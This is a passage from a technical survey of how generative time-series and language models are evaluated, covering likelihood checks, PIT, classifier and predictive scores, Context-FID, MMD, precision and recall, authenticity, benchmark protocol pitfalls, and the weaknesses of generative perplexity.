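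Grouping scores by the gap between observations reveals faults on irregular time grids. For example, the partly corrected version of the fixed-step model is wrong only at gaps of 0.01 or less. With observations at an average rate of 2 per time unit, the overall difference between its score on real data and on its own samples is 0.007 nats per observation. At the short gaps, the score is 0.82 on real data and 1.19 on samples. A hundred test sequences of 30 time units contain about 120 short gaps, enough to make this difference of 0.37 more than five times its sampling error. The overall difference of 0.007 would be too small to distinguish from sampling error.

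Grouping by generation length shows whether errors build up. Braverman and colleagues measured the entropy of each successive word in generated text and found that it rose quickly with length. The version of GPT-2 they tested had a perplexity of 23.7 on real text and 61.2 on long generations. Three other models had the same problem to a lesser degree.

Their theoretical bound does little to limit this rise. For a model with a divergence of 0.005 nats per token that generates 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, the bound allows the two scores to differ by up to 34 nats per token. The largest possible entropy is only 10.8 nats per token, so the bound rules out nothing here. Their example of a model that comes close to the worst case is essentially the leak example, with random words as the bad state.

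Cao and colleagues repeated the measurement on newer models with roughly 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Each model continued 5,000 passages of Wikipedia text, fiction or computer code for up to 1,024 tokens. The NLL on real text stayed flat or fell slightly with position, while the entropy of the generated text kept rising. In a model ten times as large, the gap between the two was only about 11% smaller on ordinary text, but about 50% smaller on code.

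One suggestion is that models derail after producing something they rarely saw in training. In a simplified version, a model has a small probability r per step of derailing into a state with C nats more entropy, so the entropy at step t is higher by about r × t × C. For the leak with random tokens, entropy at first rises by 0.005 × 7.8, or about 0.04 nats, per step. Ordinary text has a long tail of rare words and ideas, so more training data reduces r very slowly. Code has a shorter tail, which would explain the faster improvement on code.

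Lower temperatures and instruction tuning both reduced the entropy of the generated text and made the held-out likelihood worse. In the largest instruction-tuned models, entropy fell too far, below their NLL on human text. This doesn't necessarily make them bad assistants, since their developers no longer train them only to imitate human text.

### The probability integral transform

Forecasters have long used another check, which examines each prediction instead of an average. For every real value x_t, compute the probability that the model gave to values no larger than it:

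u_t = F(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1})

The probability integral transform (PIT) converts each real value x_t to u_t = F(x_t), where F is the model's cumulative distribution for the next value. If the predictions are right, a real value is equally likely to fall at any percentile of the predicted distribution, so the u_t are uniform between 0 and 1. If the model's forecasts are too wide, too many u_t fall near 0.5. When the next value can be only one of a few options, F has jumps, and *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (2021) explains that the evaluator then has to randomize. For example, if a model gives "off" and "on" a probability of 0.5 each, "off" gets a random number from 0 to 0.5 and "on" a random number from 0.5 to 1.

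*Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) uses several tests of whether the PIT values are uniform. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest distance between the observed and uniform cumulative distributions, and the Anderson–Darling test gives more weight to the extremes. But the values should also be independent, which these tests do not check. *Neural Lévy SDE for State-Dependent Risk and Density Forecasting* (2025) therefore also reports how strongly the PIT values correlate at delays of up to 20 steps.

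The coin-flip model passed the scoring check but fails a test of independence. Its PIT values on the machine's logs are uniform, but neighboring values have a correlation of 0.6 because the machine usually stays in the same state. For the fixed-step model on a grid of spacing 0.01, 81% of the PIT values lie between 0.25 and 0.75, compared with the 50% expected if they were uniform. On a grid of spacing 0.5, they are uniform and independent.

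The leak barely affects the PIT. On a real prefix, the leaky model's prediction is 99.5% the true distribution and 0.5% bad output, so no PIT value moves by more than 0.005. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would need about 74,000 steps to detect a shift that small. If all the bad values are larger than any real one, no PIT value exceeds 0.995, and a test of the range above 0.995 would need only about 600 steps, but an evaluator would have to know to test that range. Like held-out likelihood, the PIT does not measure whether the model recovers from the bad state.

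### The entropy of the samples

The NLL of a generated sequence depends on which values the model drew. An evaluator can reduce this noise without changing the expected value by recording, at each step, the entropy of the distribution the model draws from instead of the NLL of the drawn value. In the fitted on/off model's logs, the NLL of a reading is either 0.223 or 1.609, but the entropy is 0.500 at every step after the first, so a single log gives almost the exact expected value.

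Tracking the entropy through a single sample also shows where the sample went wrong. Cao and colleagues sorted Wikipedia continuations from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model by entropy. Those with the lowest entropy were repetitive or copied from the training data, those in the middle were good, and those with the highest were incoherent.

Judging short passages this way is risky, however. Wuhrmann, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025), in *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them*, collected 4,701 six-token stretches in which a model gave every token a probability of at least 0.9. Only 41% appeared word for word in its training data, so high confidence did not reliably indicate copying. Even the stretches that had the highest perplexity when scored without the preceding text made sense.

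### Which models can supply these numbers

These checks require progressively more detail about the model's probabilities.

| Check | What the model must provide | Easiest for |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring its own samples | The probability of a whole sequence | Autoregressive models and normalizing flows |
| Score by position or gap | A separate probability for each step | Autoregressive models |
| PIT | The cumulative distribution of the next value | Autoregressive models with numerical outputs |
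| Entropy of each step | The full distribution of the next value | Autoregressive models |

Generative adversarial networks cannot provide any of these directly. But if such a model can continue a real prefix, an evaluator can approximate the PIT by drawing 99 possible next values and ranking the real one among them. Every rank from 1 to 100 should be equally common.

For a model with hidden variables, such as a VRNN, an evaluator can usually compute only a bound on the likelihood. The evaluator can compare the bounds for real sequences and samples, but the gap between the bound and the true likelihood may differ between them. The network that computes the bound was trained on real sequences, so the bound may be looser on unusual samples. With a gap as large as the VRNN's on TIMIT, about 1,430 nats per recording, a difference of a few hundred nats between the bounds for real and generated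 speech would prove little.

Diffusion models that generate a whole sequence at once also have no distribution for the next value, so evaluators can't compute the PIT or the entropy of each step. An evaluator who scores a continuous diffusion model by the exact likelihood of its deterministic version must also generate the samples with that version.

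## Comparing sets of generated and real sequences

An evaluator who cannot compute a model's probabilities can still compare a set of generated sequences with a set of real ones. These two-sample checks work for any model that can generate sequences, including generative adversarial networks, and are the usual way to evaluate generative models of time series. Some involve training a neural network on the two sets, and others compare statistics of the sets directly.

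### Training a classifier to separate the sets

The discriminative score measures how well a classifier can tell generated sequences from real ones. The evaluator combines equal numbers of each, trains the classifier on part of the data, usually 80%, and measures its accuracy on the rest. The score is |accuracy − 0.5|, so it is 0 when the classifier does no better than chance and 0.5 when it is always right.

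The classifier two-sample test (C2ST) uses the same accuracy to check whether the two sets come from the same distribution. If they do, each of the classifier's answers has a 50% chance of being right. An accuracy of 53% or higher would then occur about 3% of the time on 1,000 held-out sequences, and almost never on 10,000. Because of this random variation, even a perfect model would have an average discriminative score of about 0.013 on 1,000 held-out sequences.

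The best possible classifier is right with probability (1 + TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance, so the expected score is at most TV/2. A score well above chance shows that the distributions differ, but a low score may only mean the classifier was weak. *Wavelet Flow Matching for Time Series* (Poinsignon, da Silva Gonçalves et al., 2026) uses the standard classifier, a small recurrent network with half as many hidden units as the series has variables, rounded down, so a series with seven variables gets three hidden units.

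The score also depends on sequence length. The table gives the highest expected score any classifier could achieve against the fitted on/off model, which stays in the same state with probability 0.8 instead of 0.9, and against the leak example.

| Sequence length | Fitted on/off model | Leak example |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.26 | 0.057 |
| 100 | 0.42 | 0.197 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.497 |

Benchmarks often use windows of 24 steps. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared 19 models on 13 datasets at this length in *GenTS*, a software library for testing generative models of time series. A score of 0.057 would beat the best model on 12 of those datasets, yet 99.3% of the leaky model's 1,000-step samples fail.

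Wang and colleagues warn that the discriminative score (lower is better) is sensitive to the choice of classifier. Other parts of the set-up matter too. Wang's group and Poinsignon's group both tested two existing models, Diffusion-TS and FourierDiffusion, on 24-step windows of the same public datasets, but reported very different scores.

| Dataset | Diffusion-TS: GenTS | Diffusion-TS: Poinsignon et al. | FourierDiffusion: GenTS | FourierDiffusion: Poinsignon et al. |
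|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 (electricity transformer) | 0.355 | 0.074 | 0.418 | 0.018 |
| ETTh2 (electricity transformer) | 0.409 | 0.040 | 0.329 | 0.011 |
| Stocks | 0.329 | 0.083 | 0.498 | 0.018 |
| Exchange rates | 0.384 | 0.024 | 0.434 | 0.014 |

Diffusion-TS is ahead on three of the four datasets in GenTS, while FourierDiffusion is ahead on all four in the study by Poinsignon and colleagues. GenTS capped training at 300 passes through the data and ended it early if a model stopped improving, whereas Poinsignon and colleagues used each model's released settings. That may explain much of the difference, but scaling and classifier details could also contribute. Scores from different papers are therefore not comparable, even when the dataset, window length and metric have the same names.

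### Training a forecaster on generated sequences

The predictive score measures how useful generated data are for training. The evaluator trains a small recurrent network on the generated sequences to predict the next value, then tests it on real sequences. The score is the network's mean absolute error, so lower is better. It means little without the error of the same network trained on real data, which is the level to aim for.

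*Closing the Loop* presents this score as a complement to the classifier, arguing that a model that gets the values at each time right but corrupts the dependence between consecutive steps can pass the discriminative check and fail the predictive one. The fitted model of the on/off machine does the opposite. A forecaster trained on real logs to minimize absolute error learns to repeat the current reading, and so does one trained on the fitted model's logs, where repeating is right 80% of the time. Both are wrong on 10% of real readings, so the fitted model gets a perfect predictive score, but a good classifier would identify the source of a 100-reading log 92% of the time.

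In practice, the predictive score often fails to separate models. Poinsignon and colleagues compared six models on the stock data. Five had a predictive score of 0.037, although their scores on another measure, Context-FID, differed by up to a factor of 35. The researchers describe the predictive score as largely saturated at this window length and treat small differences with caution.

The random seed used to train the generator can matter more than the choice of generator. *Training Discriminative Models to Evaluate Generative Ones* (Lesort, Stoian and colleagues, 2018) applied the same idea to labeled images. Each generator was trained with eight seeds, and a classifier trained on its images was tested on real ones. On pictures of clothing, the best run of a generative adversarial network gave 84.4% accuracy, compared with 81.9% for the best run of a variational autoencoder. Averaged over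 all eight seeds, the autoencoder did better, with 80.8% against 67.8%, because some of the adversarial training runs failed.

### Context-FID and the choice of features

Context-FID compares the sets after a neural network has converted each sequence into a list of features. The evaluator first trains an encoder, usually one called TS2Vec, on the real sequences. The encoder turns every real and generated sequence into a vector, with 320 numbers in the version that Poinsignon and colleagues used. The evaluator then computes the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of each set of vectors and measures the distance

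‖μ_real − μ_gen‖² + Tr(Σ_real + Σ_gen − 2(Σ_real Σ_gen)^{1/2})

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal. The distance is 0 when the means and covariances match, even if the feature distributions differ in other ways. Because the evaluator trains a new encoder for each dataset, a score of 0.1 on one dataset has no relation to 0.1 on another. Two small samples of real data would also score above 0, since their means and covariances differ by chance.

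Stenger, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *STEB*, tested the reliability of 41 such measures by distorting real data by known amounts. They applied 13 kinds of distortion, such as adding noise, smoothing, or removing a rare class of sequence, to ten datasets and increased the strength step by step. A reliable measure should give steadily worse scores as the distortion grows, so they rated each one by the share of pairs of distortion strengths that it ranked correctly. They confirmed that the choice of features heavily affects the final score. The distortions were deliberately simple and did not imitate the errors of real generators, so a measure that does well on them may still miss those errors.

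Checks often disagree, even within one experiment. On household energy data, Poinsignon and colleagues' own model had a better Context-FID than the competing model FlowTS (0.010 against 0.042) but a slightly worse discriminative score (0.098 against 0.079). The difference in discriminative score is about the size of the variation between repeated runs.

### Kernels, correlations and dependence scores

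Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) needs no trained network. The evaluator chooses a kernel k, a function that is large when two sequences are similar, and computes

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are real sequences, and y and y′ are generated ones. With the common Gaussian kernel, the true value is 0 only if the two distributions are identical. To judge whether an estimate above 0 could be due to chance, the evaluator pools the sets, repeatedly reassigns the labels "real" and "generated" at random, recomputes the value each time, and checks how often it is at least as large as the original estimate.

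If the kernel is too narrow, no two sequences count as similar, and if it is too wide, they all do. A Gaussian kernel also compares values at the same position, which can work poorly for sequences. For example, two logs of 100 readings differ at 50 positions on average, whether both come from the on/off machine, both from the fitted model, or one from each. Only the spread around 50 differs, typically about 11 positions for pairs of real logs and 7 for pairs from the fitted model. Applying the kernel to the number of switches in each log would make it much easier to detect the difference between real and generated logs.

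The correlational score compares how variables move together in real and generated data. For each pair of variables, the evaluator computes the correlation between their values at the same time step in each dataset, then sums the absolute differences over all pairs and divides by 10. Because the divisor is a constant instead of the number of pairs, the score depends on the number of variables (six variables have 15 pairs, while 28 have 378). The score also ignores the order of time steps, so shuffling them within each generated sequence would leave it unchanged, as long as the values from each step stayed together.

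The energy and variogram scores take one real sequence x and many samples generated for the same situation, such as possible continuations of one patient's record. With X and X′ as two independent samples, they are

Energy score = E‖X − x‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖

Variogram score = Σ (|x_s − x_t|^p − E|X_s − X_t|^p)²

The sum runs over pairs of times s and t, and p is often 0.5. Evaluators average both scores over many real sequences, and lower is better. The variogram score depends on differences between values at different times, so it responds more directly to errors in how a sequence changes, but adding 10 to every generated value wouldn't change it. For two neighboring readings of the on/off machine, it averages 0.09 for the true process, 0.10 for the fitted model and 0.25 for coin flips.

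### Direct statistics

The most transparent approach is to compute the same statistic on both sets and report the difference. Common choices are the autocorrelation (the correlation between values a fixed time apart), the spectrum, the lengths of runs and the squared increments. The result for each set is a number, a curve or a histogram.

| Statistic | On/off machine | Fitted model | Coin flip |
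|---|---|---|---|
| Autocorrelation, one reading apart | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Autocorrelation, five readings apart | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Average run of one state | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Strength of the slowest fluctuations (coin flip = 1) | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Squared increments per reading | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Each row helps a developer see what to fix, which a discriminative score of 0.42 does not. However, direct statistics detect only the faults that someone thought to measure. Short windows also distort some of these statistics. A window of 24 readings cuts off many runs that average ten readings, so an evaluator must either treat real and generated windows identically or use longer windows.

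### Zeros, shuffled samples and random seeds

Xu (2026), in *Evaluating Generative Time-Series Models on Data with Point Masses*, compared direct statistics with a standard forecast score on data that contain many exact zeros, such as rainfall, ride requests and orders for spare parts. A model with continuous outputs almost never generates an exact zero, so Xu treated values below a threshold chosen on separate validation data as zeros. The main statistic was the error in the lengths of runs of zeros, measured as the average number of steps by which generated runs would have to grow or shrink to match the distribution of real ones.

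The first problem was that the standard protocol scores forecasts of only the last few steps of each series. In a dataset of ride requests, 46.9% of all values were zeros, but only 5.3% of the values in those last steps were. In a dataset of COVID deaths, the figures were 42.3% and 13.1%. A model could therefore score well on these steps without having learned when zeros occur.

Changing the test windows reversed one of Xu's conclusions about a simple "hurdle" model, in which a classifier decides at each step whether the next value is zero, given the model's own earlier output. The model's output drifted on the final windows, and Xu had presented this as a warning about exposure bias. Xu then held out whole series and drew test windows from their full length, which raised the share of zeros in the ride-request windows to 59.1%. On the new windows, the hurdle model had a lower run-length error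 than a flow-based model on five of six datasets, and the lowest of all seven models on four. The new protocol did not help with the COVID data, whose zeros come from the period before the outbreak, so Xu excluded that data.

The second problem is that the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), a common way to score forecasts, depends only on the forecast for each time separately. For a forecast X of the real value y at one time, the CRPS is E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|, where X′ is an independent draw from the same forecast, and evaluators average it over all times. For the on/off machine, samples generated from scratch by the true process, the fitted model and a coin flip all have the same expected CRPS, because all three are on half the time.

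Xu measured the consequences with a control. Suppose a model has generated 100 futures for a window. At each time step, the evaluator shuffles the 100 values among the futures, independently of the other steps. This keeps the same values at each step, so the CRPS is unchanged, but each future now jumps between unrelated samples. If the run-length error doesn't get worse, the dependence over time that the model had learned was not helping it produce realistic runs.

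The table compares the flow-based model, its shuffled samples and the hurdle model. Lower values are better throughout. The flow's errors are averages over five training seeds.

| Dataset | Run-length error: flow | Run-length error: flow, shuffled | Run-length error: hurdle | CRPS: flow, shuffled or not | CRPS: hurdle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.33 | 1.12 | 0.31 | 3.03 | 4.01 |
| Solar power | 0.71 | 0.93 | 1.23 | 5.50 | 20.4 |
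| Uber trips | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.08 | 3.10 | 8.79 |
| Ride requests | 19.8 | 21.0 | 0.13 | 3.11 | 2.27 |
| Weather | 0.52 | 1.37 | 0.10 | 1.81 | 1.76 |
| Car parts | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.43 | 0.36 |

On rain, shuffling more than tripled the flow's error, so the flow had learned something useful about how long dry spells last. On ride requests, shuffling made little difference because the flow's samples were already poor. Their runs of zeros averaged 5.8 steps, compared with 26.7 in the real data. On car parts, the shuffled samples were better than the unshuffled ones. Xu notes that the control tests only the chosen statistic, so a model that fails it for run lengths may still have learned, for example, a seasonal pattern.

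The CRPS and the run-length error also rank the models differently. On rain and Uber trips, the flow has the best CRPS of the seven models, but the hurdle model has more realistic runs. The flow would be a sensible choice for forecasting each hour separately, but not for predicting how long a dry spell will last.

The third problem was that the flow's results varied with the random seed, while the other models gave the same result every time. Across the five seeds, the standard deviation of the flow's run-length error was between 7% and 62% of the average, depending on the dataset, and on solar power the largest error was about four times the smallest. In an earlier version with three seeds, the flow's learned dependence appeared to harm its run lengths on both Uber trips and car parts. With five seeds, it appeared to do so only on car parts.

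Finally, the ranking of the models depended on the statistic. Xu ranked the seven models by run-length error, two other summaries of run lengths, autocorrelation and spectrum. The hurdle model had the best average rank on every statistic except autocorrelation, where the flow was slightly ahead (2.0 to 2.2). The rankings by the two other run-length summaries agreed closely with the ranking by run-length error, with rank correlations of 0.84 and 0.92. The rankings by autocorrelation and spectrum had a correlation of only 0.45 with each other. In theory these two statistics contain the same information about a stable process, so the disagreement probably comes from how each comparison weights slow and fast fluctuations.

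The method of combining results across datasets can also change which model wins. Corani, Damato and colleagues (2026), in *Model selection with proper scoring rules on data sets of time series*, drew 100,000 test sets from a standard Gaussian and scored two forecasts of its 99th percentile, one correct and one from a Gaussian that was 15% too narrow. The correct forecast always had the better average score. By average rank, the wrong forecast won when each test set had 4 or 28 values, and lost only when each had 100. The narrow forecast does slightly better on most short test sets, because they contain no extreme values, and much worse on the few that contain them. Ranks don't reflect the size of those losses. Xu and Poinsignon and colleagues both report average ranks, and Wang and colleagues count how often each model finishes in the top three, so their summaries could hide rare but large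 failures.

### Separating implausible samples from missing variety

A single distance does not show whether a model generates implausible sequences or fails to cover the variety of real ones, so precision and recall measure the two separately. Precision is the share of generated samples that fall where real data occur, and recall is the share of real samples that fall where the model can generate. Evaluators convert sequences to features and approximate each region with spheres, one centered on each sample and extending to one of its near neighbors.

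In the leak example, 0.7% of 1,000-step samples are sound, so precision is 0.7%, while recall is 100% because the model can produce every real sequence. A model that generates only plausible sequences but covers just 1% of the real variety has 100% precision and 1% recall. But these definitions ignore proportions, so the fitted on/off model and the coin-flip model both have 100% precision and recall.

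*Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (Naeem, Oh and colleagues, 2020) showed that precision and recall estimated from samples can also fail to detect that two distributions are identical, and that outliers distort both metrics. The sphere around an outlier is large because its neighbors are far away, so implausible samples can fall inside it and count as realistic. The paper replaces precision with density, which counts how many real spheres contain each generated sample, and recall with coverage, the share of real spheres that contain at least one generated sample.

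*How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* (Alaa, van Breugel and colleagues, 2022) introduced measures of precision and recall that again account for proportions. α-precision is the share of generated samples that fall in the smallest region containing a fraction α of the real data. β-recall is the share of real samples that fall in the smallest region containing a fraction β of the generated data. A perfect model has an α-precision of α and a β-recall of β at every level. For 100 readings of the on/off machine, the most typical 93% of real logs are those with at most 14 switches. Only 9% of the fitted model's logs have that few, so its α-precision is 9% when α is 93%. A model that always prints "on" has an α-precision that is too high, close to 100% when α is 50%.

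Alaa and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits by gradually replacing the other digits with zeros. Ordinary precision and recall did not change until only zeros were left, but β-recall fell steadily. They also used several measures to choose among four generators of synthetic COVID patient records, then trained a model on each chosen generator's records to predict deaths among real patients. The model scored 0.55 when they chose the generator by ordinary precision and 0.79 when they chose it by α-precision, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

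All these measures are among the 12 that Räisä and colleagues found unreliable. In one of their 14 checks, the real and generated data differ in one dimension and are identical in many others. A sequence model with a fault in one variable or at one time step produces data that differ from real data in much the same way.

### Pictures and copies

Evaluators usually look at the data as well. They plot a few sequences, or they use t-SNE, which places real and generated sequences on a two-dimensional map with similar ones close together, and check whether the two sets overlap. Some also plot the distribution of all the values, ignoring their order in time. Lesort and colleagues call visual assessment very subjective. It also favors models that memorize, since a model that returns stored training sequences produces realistic plots and an overlapping map. A measure that closely matches visual judgments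 may have the same bias. *CENTS* (2025) reports that Context-FID generally agreed best with visual evaluations of synthetic electricity data.

Copying real data can also earn a high score. In Hide-and-Seek, a 2020 contest to synthesize intensive-care records, the judges ranked 16 entries by how well predictive models trained on the synthetic data performed. The winner added Gaussian noise to real records. When Alaa and colleagues evaluated the entries again, the winner had competitive precision and recall but was one of the least authentic entries.

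Alaa and colleagues' authenticity score finds the training sequence nearest to each generated one. If no other training sequence is as close to that training sequence as the generated one is, the score counts the generated sequence as a copy. This happens whenever the two are each other's nearest neighbors, which is common even for new sequences. For data with a smooth distribution, it happens to two thirds of new samples in one dimension, and the share falls only to one half as the number of dimensions grows. A perfect generator would therefore have an authenticity of about 0.33 to 0.5. Alaa and colleagues assume that new sequences will almost never be counted as copies when the training set is large, and they interpret a score of 0.4 as a sign that 60% of patients may have personal information exposed. But a generator that copied nobody could get the same score. It makes more sense to compare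 the score with the authenticity of real records that were kept out of training.

A lookup table of training sequences can pass most two-sample checks, even against new real data, because its contents are samples from the true process. Held-out likelihood is useful here because it is very poor for such a table.

### Faults between the observed times

All of these checks miss errors between observations if the evaluator computes them on the training grid. At a spacing of 0.5, for example, the fixed-step model would do as well as a perfect model on every check. At a spacing of 0.01, its squared increments alone would be enough to detect the error, but the evaluator needs real values at that spacing, such as those from thinning a dense record.

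Benchmarks of these checks do not cover this case. The 13 distortions in Stenger and colleagues' benchmark all change the values at recorded times. They also fill missing values by interpolation when preparing the data. If the real set contains interpolated stretches, a model that reproduces the straight lines between readings will score better than one that generates realistic variation there.

### How many samples and repeats benchmarks use

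In GenTS, the main comparison of models that generate from scratch uses windows of 24 steps with at most 16 variables. Wang and colleagues give one number for each model and dataset, with no spread, and do not report the number of generated windows or training seeds. For forecasting, they predict 96 steps from the previous 96, and for filling gaps, they hide 20% of the values in 24-step windows. For both tasks, they draw 50 samples per window and report the CRPS and the error of the average forecast. Neither metric depends on how the values within a sample are related.

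Poinsignon and colleagues compare equal numbers of generated and real windows. At 24 steps, they train each model three times and compute every score five times per run. At 32, 64 and 128 steps, they train each model once and compute the scores five times on the same generated set, which they point out measures the variability of the metric and not of training. The variability of training can be large. On brain recordings at 24 steps, Diffusion-TS had an average discriminative score of 0.312 with a standard deviation of 0.176, so a single run could have made it look either good or very poor.

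The number of windows also overstates the amount of data. One of the electricity datasets has 17,420 hourly readings, which give 17,397 overlapping windows of 24 steps but only 725 non-overlapping ones. The stock data give 3,662 overlapping windows and 153 non-overlapping ones. Neighboring windows share 23 of their 24 values, so a random split puts near-copies of the held-out real windows into the classifier's training data. Splitting the original series by time before cutting it into windows avoids this.

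An evaluator can estimate the best achievable value of any of these scores by computing it between two separate samples of real data, each the same size as the sets to be compared. If a model scores about the same as the second real sample, that score can't distinguish its output from real data at that sample size. To estimate a model's variability fairly, the evaluator must repeat the whole process from training onward with several seeds. Xu used five seeds, which changed one conclusion, and Lesort and colleagues used eight.

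## Scoring generated text with a second language model

Evaluators of time-series models compare generated sequences with real ones. Researchers who build diffusion language models more often report the perplexity of generated text under a second language model, usually GPT-2 Large. This generative perplexity (lower is better) requires only samples from the model being evaluated.

Researchers rely on a second model to score text from diffusion models because a diffusion model's exact likelihood is generally out of reach, and the bounds used instead can rank models in the wrong order, as they can for speech models. *SOL* (Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues, 2026) reports that the bound is tight for models that start from blanks and looser for models that start from random tokens, so a model may score better only because its bound is tighter. Many recent models have no bound because they take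 their own previous prediction as an input, and real text has no such prediction. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* found perplexity informative within a family of diffusion models but sometimes misleading across families, much as Lee and colleagues found for translation systems.

The bound also leaves out errors that the sampler adds. Training tests how well the network predicts a missing token from the others, but tokens that the sampler fills in during the same step can't depend on each other. *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) gives the example of a two-word city name that comes out as "New Angeles". In another example, two bits agree 70% of the time in the data. A two-step sampler fills in both bits at once half the time, and those pairs agree only 50% of the time, so the bits agree 60%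 of the time overall even if the network's predictions are perfect. If the predictions exaggerate the agreement to 90%, the sampled bits agree 70% of the time, which matches the data even though the predictions are worse.

One exception is a diffusion model that starts with every position blank and whose sampler uses a deterministic rule to choose which positions to fill. *DUEL* shows how to compute the exact likelihood of such a model.

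### What generative perplexity measures

Let q be the generator's distribution over texts and r the scorer's. Averaging over texts drawn from q gives

E[−log r(x)] = E[−log q(x)] + E[log (q(x) / r(x))] = H(q) + KL(q‖r)

Dividing this sum by the number of tokens and exponentiating gives the generative perplexity. Held-out NLL is also an entropy plus a divergence, H(p) + KL(p‖q), but its entropy is the data's, which is the same for every model. The entropy in generative perplexity is the generator's, so a generator can lower its score by producing less varied text, without matching the scorer's distribution any better. If the divergence stays fixed, a drop in entropy of 0.3 nats per token cuts the perplexity by about a quarter.

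The reverse divergence adds only a small penalty when the generator lacks variety. It also measures the generator's distance from the scoring model, not from the distribution of real text.

Suppose the scorer is the true process of the on/off machine, which is the best possible scorer. The table gives the entropy and divergence, in nats per reading, for long logs.

| Generator | Entropy | Reverse KL from the scorer | Generative perplexity |
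|---|---|---|---|
| True process | 0.325 | 0 | 1.38 |
| Fitted model | 0.500 | 0.044 | 1.72 |
| Coin flip | 0.693 | 0.511 | 3.33 |
| Always "on" | 0 | 0.105 | 1.11 |

The score ranks the true process, the fitted model and the coin flip correctly, but a generator that only prints "on" scores better than all three.

For any scorer r, a generator gets the best possible expected score by always outputting the text to which r gives the highest probability. The expected score is the average of −log r(x) over the generator's texts, where lower is better, and an average cannot be lower than its smallest term. A perfect copy of the scorer does worse, unless the scorer gives every text the same probability.

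The scorer also has an advantage when it is one of the models under test, because its divergence from itself is zero. With GPT-2 Large as the scorer, Kornhardt and colleagues measured a perplexity of 7.5 for its own text and 8.5 for text from the stronger GPT-2 XL.

Subtracting the generator's entropy from the average negative log-likelihood under the second model would give the KL divergence from the generator to that model, but nobody can estimate the entropy from a set of samples. Nearly every text in a typical set of 1,024 is unique, so the simplest estimate is about ln 1,024, or 6.9 nats, for almost any model. The actual entropy is about 3,100 nats for a model that generates 1,024-token texts with a perplexity of 20.

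### Word entropy as a safeguard

Researchers usually report word entropy as well. For each generated text, they count how often each token appears, compute the entropy of those frequencies, and average the result over all texts. A text that repeats a few words has low word entropy. *RangeSWA* (2026) marks results below 5 as low in diversity and also reports how many four-word sequences recur within a text.

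Papers differ in how they average perplexity over generated texts. *Diffusion Language Models as Open Quantum Systems* (2026) averages the perplexities of individual texts, while other work averages the NLLs and then takes the exponential. For two texts with NLLs of 2 and 4 nats per token, the first method gives a perplexity of 31 and the second gives 20.

Word entropy reveals repetition within a text but not between texts. Kornhardt and colleagues took 3,000 real web texts and gradually replaced them with copies of a single text. Word entropy stayed at about 5.44 throughout, and generative perplexity improved from 14.1 to 8.9.

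Amin and colleagues prove that no pair of such scores can solve this problem if both rate texts one at a time, because a generator with at most two different outputs can reach any optimal trade-off between them. Each text is a point on a plot of one score against the other, and a generator's average scores are the average of its texts' points, weighted by how often it produces each text. The best trade-offs therefore lie on a single point or on a line between two points.

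### Four samplers with no training

Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, tested how far this weakness goes in practice. Their paper appeared in June 2026, and they revised it in October. They built four samplers that use only counts of common words and phrases, with no trained network and no access to the scorer:

- The independent sampler draws every token separately from the most common tokens in the training text.
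- The mirror sampler draws the first half of the text in this way and then copies it as the second half.
- The periodic sampler lists the most common tokens in order of frequency and repeats the list until the text is long enough, so its output is always the same.
- The phrase sampler joins randomly chosen five-token phrases from among the most common ones.

The scorer was GPT-2 Large. Each text had 1,024 tokens for OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and 128 tokens for LM1B, a collection of news sentences.

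| Source | OpenWebText: generative perplexity | OpenWebText: word entropy | LM1B: generative perplexity | LM1B: word entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real text | 17.1 | 5.48 | 56.9 | 4.33 |
| Autoregressive baseline | 35.3 | 5.58 | – | – |
| Diffusion model with the lowest perplexity | 19.3 | 5.39 | 72.1 | 4.19 |
| Periodic sampler | 19.6 | 5.93 | 29.4 | 4.16 |
| Mirror sampler | 40.8 | 5.20 | 62.0 | 3.84 |
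| Phrase sampler | 60.7 | 4.63 | 79.4 | 4.04 |
| Independent sampler | 99.9 | 3.78 | 75.0 | 2.99 |

On OpenWebText, the periodic sampler's output begins ", the. to of and a in" and continues through 400 common tokens. Only one trained model scored better, and the sampler's word entropy was higher than that of real text. On LM1B, its perplexity was about half that of real text.

GPT-2 Large probably gives this list a good score because it continues patterns well. It should assign very low probability to the first pass through the 400 tokens, but the other 624 tokens are repeats. If the repeats add almost nothing to the total negative log-likelihood, a perplexity of 19.6 over the whole text corresponds to about 7.6 nats per token on the first pass, or a perplexity of about 2,000.

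Other list lengths scored even better. On OpenWebText, Franca and Tong found periodic samplers with perplexities between 4.73 and 7.14 and word entropies between 5.18 and 5.64, which is within the range of the trained models. Counting repeated four-word sequences, as *RangeSWA* does, would detect these samplers, but not a sampler that always returned the same real article.

*Generative Frontiers* (Pynadath, Shi and Zhang, 2026) proposes a more careful way to use the two scores. An evaluator varies each model's temperature, plots perplexity against word entropy, and compares the models where their word entropies are equal. This is an improvement for trained models, because small changes in temperature reversed the ranking of three diffusion models whose word entropies stayed within about 0.3 of each other. But the method assumes that word entropy ranks generators in the same order as the entropy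 of their whole output. A periodic sampler has an output entropy of zero, yet it would beat every trained model on such a plot.

### Comparing whole sets of texts

Franca and Tong then scored 12 trained models and the four samplers with measures that compare a set of generated texts with a set of real ones.

MAUVE compares a set of generated texts with a set of human-written texts. It converts each text to a vector using GPT-2 Large, sorts the vectors from both sets into clusters, and compares the share of each set that falls into each cluster. The score ranges from about 0 for sets with no overlap to 1 for matching sets.

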